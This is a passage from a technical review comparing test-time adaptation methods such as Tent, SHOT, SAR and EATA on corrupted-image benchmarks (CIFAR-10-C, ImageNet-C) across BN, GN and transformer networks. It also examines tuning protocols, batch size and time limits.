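Zhao and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison of BN and GN than the separate papers do. Re-estimation alone lowered the error of their BN ResNet-50 from 82.4% to 72.3%. SAR lowered it to 59.1%, so its gradient updates removed 18% of the error that remained after re-estimation. SAR also removed 18% of the GN ResNet-50's error, and the two networks' final errors differed by about one percentage point.

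The networks compared on CIFAR-10-C are even more closely matched. Zhao and colleagues adapted two ResNet-26s, one with BN and one with GN. They used the same pretraining procedure throughout the benchmark, so the two networks probably differ in little besides normalization. The table gives their errors at severity 5, along with those of a small vision transformer.

| Method | ResNet-26, BN | ResNet-26, GN | ViT-Small, LN |
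|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 44.3% | 30.9% | 14.2% |
| Re-estimation | 27.5% | | |
| Tent | 21.7% | 36.8% | 8.1% |
| SAR | 21.9% | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| SHOT | 21.0% | 20.8% | 7.4% |
| Test-time training | 20.0% | 20.2% | 5.9% |

SHOT (Liang and colleagues' pseudo-labeling method) and test-time training (Sun and colleagues' rotation task) both brought the two ResNets to almost the same error, although the BN network started 13.4 points behind. Test-time training cut error by 24.3 points on the BN network and 10.7 on the GN network, and the 13.6-point difference almost exactly matches the initial gap. Adaptation thus removed an extra weakness in the BN network, and it gave both networks a gain of about 10 points that did not depend on BN.

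Tent made the GN network worse. Its error on Gaussian noise rose from 56.1% to 86.4%, although its error on defocus blur fell from 21.6% to 14.7%. Rusak and colleagues had found very little gain on their own matched GN network, but they tried only simple objectives on it. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the objective was the cause, but they used test labels to choose the settings, so they measured potential rather than typical performance.

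How often the network is reset also affects the comparison. When Zhao and colleagues reset it after every batch, Tent gained 12.1 points on the BN ResNet-50, where re-estimating the normalization statistics takes effect within a single batch, but only 0.5 on the GN network and 0.8 on the transformer. Without the resets, Tent gained 23.6 points on the transformer. Resetting after every batch could easily make Tent appear to work only with BN.

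### Do better starting networks gain more?

Zhao and colleagues also varied the quality of the network before adaptation. They saved copies of a ResNet-26 at different points in its training on CIFAR-10, trained a new final layer for each copy, and adapted the copies to CIFAR-10-C. The copies that were more accurate on corrupted images before adaptation were also more accurate afterward. SHOT lowered the accuracy of some of the poorest copies. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more effective on better networks.

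This is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that gains shrink as the baseline improves. If networks with 20%, 40% and 60% accuracy all gained 15 points, accuracy before and after adaptation would be perfectly correlated, even though the better networks gained no more. The least accurate copies had also barely learned to recognize the classes, so their predictions gave the adaptation methods little useful information. Comparing them with better-trained copies is different from comparing a fully trained standard network with a fully trained robust one.

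Their experiment with data augmentation comes closer to answering that question. They trained networks with no augmentation, with random crops and flips, and with three stronger recipes, including AugMix and PixMix, which blends photographs with fractals and other synthetic pictures. AugMix and PixMix made the unadapted networks much more accurate on corrupted images, but adaptation improved them only a little further. When fully trained, these networks were still the most accurate after adaptation.

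Strong augmentation reduced the gains from adaptation for ResNet-26, WideResNet-40-2 and a compact vision transformer. The transformer has no stored BN statistics to replace, so augmentation must also reduce gains that come from other effects of adaptation. This supports the claim that adaptation partly makes up for weaker training.

However, the effect may depend on the dataset. Re-estimation barely helped Rusak and colleagues' AugMix network on CIFAR-10-C, but it helped Schneider and colleagues' AugMix ResNet-50 a lot on ImageNet-C.

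Good features do not ensure a low error after adaptation if the final layer is poor. Zhao and colleagues froze a well-trained feature extractor and trained its final layer on data with very unequal numbers of images per class. When the test images had the same mix of classes as that data, SHOT lowered the error from 12.6% to 5.4%. When all classes were equally common, SHOT lowered the error from 76.1% to 67.4%, but Tent raised it to 80.1%.

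### Which method rankings change with the architecture?

Yu and colleagues ran ten of their methods on both a BN ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Rank | ViT-B/16 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.2% | | 31.6% | |
| EATA | 48.3% | 1 | 64.8% | 1 |
| SAR | 45.9% | 2 | 63.3% | 3 |
| SHOT | 45.1% | 3 | 64.4% | 2 |
| Tent | 43.8% | 4 | 51.1% | 4 |
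| CoTTA | 38.9% | 5 | 44.4% | 5 |
| NRC | 32.1% | 6 | 13.6% | 10 |
| AdaContrast | 27.5% | 7 | 34.9% | 7 |
| PLUE | 18.9% | 8 | 42.9% | 6 |
| T3A | 18.1% | 9 | 32.2% | 8 |
| LAME | 18.0% | 10 | 31.4% | 9 |

The same five methods lead on both networks, and the rank correlation is about 0.85. NRC, which trains the network to give the same class to images with similar features, changes the most. It gained 14 points on the ResNet-50 and lost 18 points on the ViT.

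Little of NRC's gain on the ResNet-50 may come from its training. Re-estimating the BN statistics alone reached 31.7%, so the training added at most half a point if NRC also replaced the statistics. On the ViT, which has no such statistics to replace, NRC's training only did harm. PLUE, which corrects pseudo-labels by comparing each image with its neighbors, did worse than re-estimation alone on the ResNet-50 but gained 11 points on the ViT. A method's ranking on a BN network therefore may not show whether its training works.

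T3A, which changes only the final classifier, and LAME, which changes only the output, barely helped either network. Zhao and colleagues found that T3A slightly raised the error of all three of their ImageNet-C networks. These results suggest that corruption mainly damages the features, and that a method has to change how the network computes them.

Yu and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed more often on the ViT than on the ResNet-50, especially on snow and frost. Tent averaged 56.0% on the other 13 corruptions but reached only 18.7% on snow and 20.0% on frost. After ten passes through the images, its accuracy on snow and frost was below 1%. On frost, SAR reached 40.1% and EATA 66.2%. Settings chosen on Gaussian noise can evidently fail on other corruptions.

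### A shared problem with the transformer's baseline

The vision transformer (ViT) gained more than the BN ResNet-50 in the benchmarks by Zhao and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues. However, their ViTs started at unusually low accuracies of 33.1% and 31.6%, close to the 29.9% that Niu and colleagues reported in 2023.

The three networks also do well and badly on the same corruptions. All of them classified 15.8% of the snow images correctly and between 43% and 45% of the low-contrast images. Wang and colleagues scaled their images with the constant 0.5 that Kojima and colleagues list for vision transformers. Wang's ViT reached 36.3% on snow and only 10.2% on low contrast. The other three studies therefore probably used the same weights and preprocessing, including any error in image scaling.

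Such an error would inflate the gains. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, EATA reached 64.8% accuracy, reducing the error by 49% from their starting point. If the network should have started at 55.5% accuracy, as the ViT in Niu and colleagues' 2024 paper did, the reduction would be only 21%. That is slightly less than the 24% by which EATA's updates reduced the error of Yu and colleagues' ResNet-50 after re-estimation.

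### Why Tent helps a transformer in one study and harms it in another

Tent lowered the ViT's error by 23.6 points in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark and by 19.5 points in Yu and colleagues', but raised it from 63.2% to 77.7% in Wang and colleagues' survey.

To use the methods on transformers, Wang and colleagues replaced BN updates with LN updates, took the class token as the image's feature vector, and removed any parts that need BN. With batches of 16, four of the eight methods did better than the unadapted ViT: ROID, SAR, RoTTA and conjugate pseudo-labeling (a relative of Tent that predicts again after each update). RoTTA gained only 0.4 points, perhaps because it had lost its own version of BN. The other four did worse than the unadapted ViT: Tent, CoTTA, MEMO and TAST (which adds small trainable modules after the feature extractor).

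Wang and colleagues used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001 by default. They also tried a rate of 0.0001 and a simpler optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The table gives the ViT's error on ImageNet-C with each choice.

| Method | Adam, rate 0.001 | Adam, rate 0.0001 | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 46.7% | 56.0% | 93.8% |
| SAR | 52.7% | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| Conjugate pseudo-labels | 61.0% | 50.6% | 47.6% |
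| RoTTA | 62.8% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| TAST | 69.8% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| Tent | 77.7% | 55.1% | 67.8% |
| CoTTA, all weights | 85.2% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| MEMO | 90.3% | 66.2% | 83.5% |

With a smaller learning rate, Tent gained 8.1 points instead of losing 14.4. Tuning therefore explains why the studies disagree about whether Tent helps, but not necessarily why its gains differ in size. The errors that Wang and colleagues reported for single corruptions are all multiples of 0.02 percentage points, which suggests that they used only 5,000 images per corruption. Tent would then have had fewer images to learn from.

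No single setting is fair to every method. ROID was the best method with Adam at the default rate and the worst with SGD. When each method uses its best setting from the table, ROID's lead over Tent shrinks from 31.0 points to 8.4.

Wang and colleagues also compared updating only the LN parameters with updating every weight. On ImageNet-C, CoTTA's error rose from 72.4% with LN updates to 85.2% with full updates, and MEMO's rose from 90.3% to almost 100%. They conclude that LN updates are important for good performance. LN updates did less damage than full updates, but even with LN updates, both methods did worse than the unadapted network. Kojima and colleagues found that a method with a suitable loss benefits from updating more of the weights.

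In their tests, the unadapted Swin had 54.6% error, lower than any method except SAR and ROID achieved on the ViT. SAR raised Swin's error to 55.4%, Tent to 78.5% and conjugate pseudo-labeling to 83.8%. These increases may reflect poor tuning as much as the stronger backbone, because the same default settings had already made Tent fail on the ViT.

### Choosing the settings with test labels

Zhao and colleagues tested how much tuning affects Tent's accuracy by varying its learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.05 and its number of steps per batch from one to five. On CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, accuracy ranged from 14.5% to 73.7%.

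They then tried using the true labels to choose the best version of the network for each batch. With SHOT, this helped for the first few batches, but accuracy soon fell. The method carries the chosen parameters forward, and those that suit one batch best can be a poor starting point for the next. Their benchmark therefore used two protocols, both of which relied on the test labels. One reset the network after every batch, and the other searched for the best learning rate and number of steps for the whole stream.

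Zhao and colleagues intended this search to estimate each method's best possible performance, but it did not find the upper limit. Tent reached 38.1% accuracy on their BN ResNet-50, while Yu and colleagues obtained 43.8% with settings chosen only on Gaussian noise. The unadapted accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. Zhao and colleagues used SGD throughout, so their search could not have found better settings that required a different optimizer.

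### Batch renormalization and small batches

Mounsaveng and colleagues studied the more practical case in which only a few images arrive at a time. They compared Tent on an ordinary BN ResNet-50, the same network with batch renormalization, a GN ResNet-50 and a ViT-Base.

Batch renormalization keeps moving averages $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of the batch mean and standard deviation. At test time, these averages come from the test batches seen so far. With the current batch's statistics $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$, the layer computes

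$$\hat{x} = r\,\frac{x-\mu_B}{\sigma_B} + d, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_B-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The batch statistics cancel out, leaving $\hat{x} = (x-\mu)/\sigma$, so the output depends on the steadier moving averages. The gradients still depend on the current batch because the layer treats $r$ and $d$ as constants during backpropagation.

If each new batch contributes 10% to the moving average and the batches are independent, the variance of the averaged mean eventually falls to $0.1/1.9$, or 1/19, of the variance from one batch. With batches of two images, the layer's mean would then be as reliable as one computed from 38 images.

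The table gives Tent's accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5.

| Network | Batch of 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, BN | 39.4% | 33.3% | 20.8% | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, batch renormalization | 43.3% | 41.4% | 37.7% | 30.8% | 20.3% |
| ResNet-50, GN | 24.2% | 24.1% | 24.0% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| ViT-Base, LN | 51.0% | 50.9% | 50.9% | 50.9% | 50.9% |

Batch renormalization prevented the total failure with single images, but the network still depended on batch size. One reason may be that the gradients use the statistics of a single image. Adding Mounsaveng and colleagues' other techniques hardly changed the single-image result, which suggests that training contributed very little to it.

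The GN network's accuracy was stable across batch sizes but low. The network had 30.6% accuracy without adaptation in Niu and colleagues' experiments, so Tent probably harmed it at every batch size. Zhao and colleagues' results agree, since Tent raised their GN network's error by 6.4 points.

Mounsaveng and colleagues then added three techniques to Tent. One excludes images with uncertain predictions. Another divides the class scores by 1.2 before computing probabilities, which makes the network less confident. The third keeps a running estimate of how often the network predicts each class and gives less weight to images from frequently predicted classes.

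This reweighting mattered most for the GN network. With batches of 16, reweighting, filtering and the confidence correction together gave 46.5% accuracy. Without filtering, accuracy was still 46.4%, but without reweighting it was only 26.9%. Reweighting probably helps because it works against collapse. If a network begins to give most images the same label, those images lose influence on the next updates. The BN network reached 46.9% with its own best combination, so the two ResNets again ended with nearly the same accuracy.

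The reweighting needs a small change for single images because it divides each image's weight by the total weight of the batch. A single image therefore always has a weight of 1, and the method becomes ordinary Tent. Mounsaveng and colleagues kept a record of recent weights to compare against. With a record of two weights, the GN network's accuracy rose from 23.9% to 38.9%.

Their ViT results with single images also conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that Tent's accuracy fell to 2% rather than staying at 51%. LN doesn't use batch statistics, so the difference must come from the weights, the images or the updates. If Wang and colleagues kept the same learning rate for single images, each image would have caused an update as large as one from a full batch. Hwang and colleagues, who reduced the rate in proportion to the batch size, also measured 51%.

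### Computing time and the continued use of ResNet-50

A different kind of benchmark accounts for the time adaptation takes. Alfarra and colleagues (2024) sent batches as fast as the unadapted network could process them. A slow method misses some batches, so it has fewer chances to adapt, and a fallback network classifies the batches it misses. Sreeram and colleagues report that simple, fast methods did better under these conditions than slower, more sophisticated ones.

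If adaptation takes a time $\delta$ per batch and batches arrive every $\gamma$, the method misses $\lceil \delta/\gamma \rceil - 1$ batches after each one it adapts to. By Sreeram and colleagues' timings, Tent takes about 2.5 times as long as no adaptation, so it would adapt to one batch in three. Re-estimation takes only 6% longer than no adaptation but would still miss every other batch. Sreeram and colleagues criticize this stepwise penalty and instead use time limits in milliseconds, with a short buffer for waiting batches.

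Time limits probably favor BN networks, because re-estimating the normalization statistics gives them part of their gain with almost no extra computation. GN and LN networks depend more on gradient updates, which take longer, so a speed ranking from a BN ResNet-50 may not hold for them.

Sreeram and colleagues' main comparison, published in 2026, still tests nine methods on a ResNet-50, which they chose so they could compare results directly with earlier work. Without time limits, CMF was the most accurate method on most corruptions, but it lost in 211 of 240 time-limited tests. Their additional experiments include a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C, where they report that time limits also changed the rankings.

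Other recent work relies less on the standard BN ResNet-50. For ImageNet-C, Hwang and colleagues used a GN ResNet-50 and a ViT, while Sójka and colleagues tested two BN networks and three LN networks. The BN ResNet-50 remains a common reference point in 2026, but researchers now measure large gains on other networks too.
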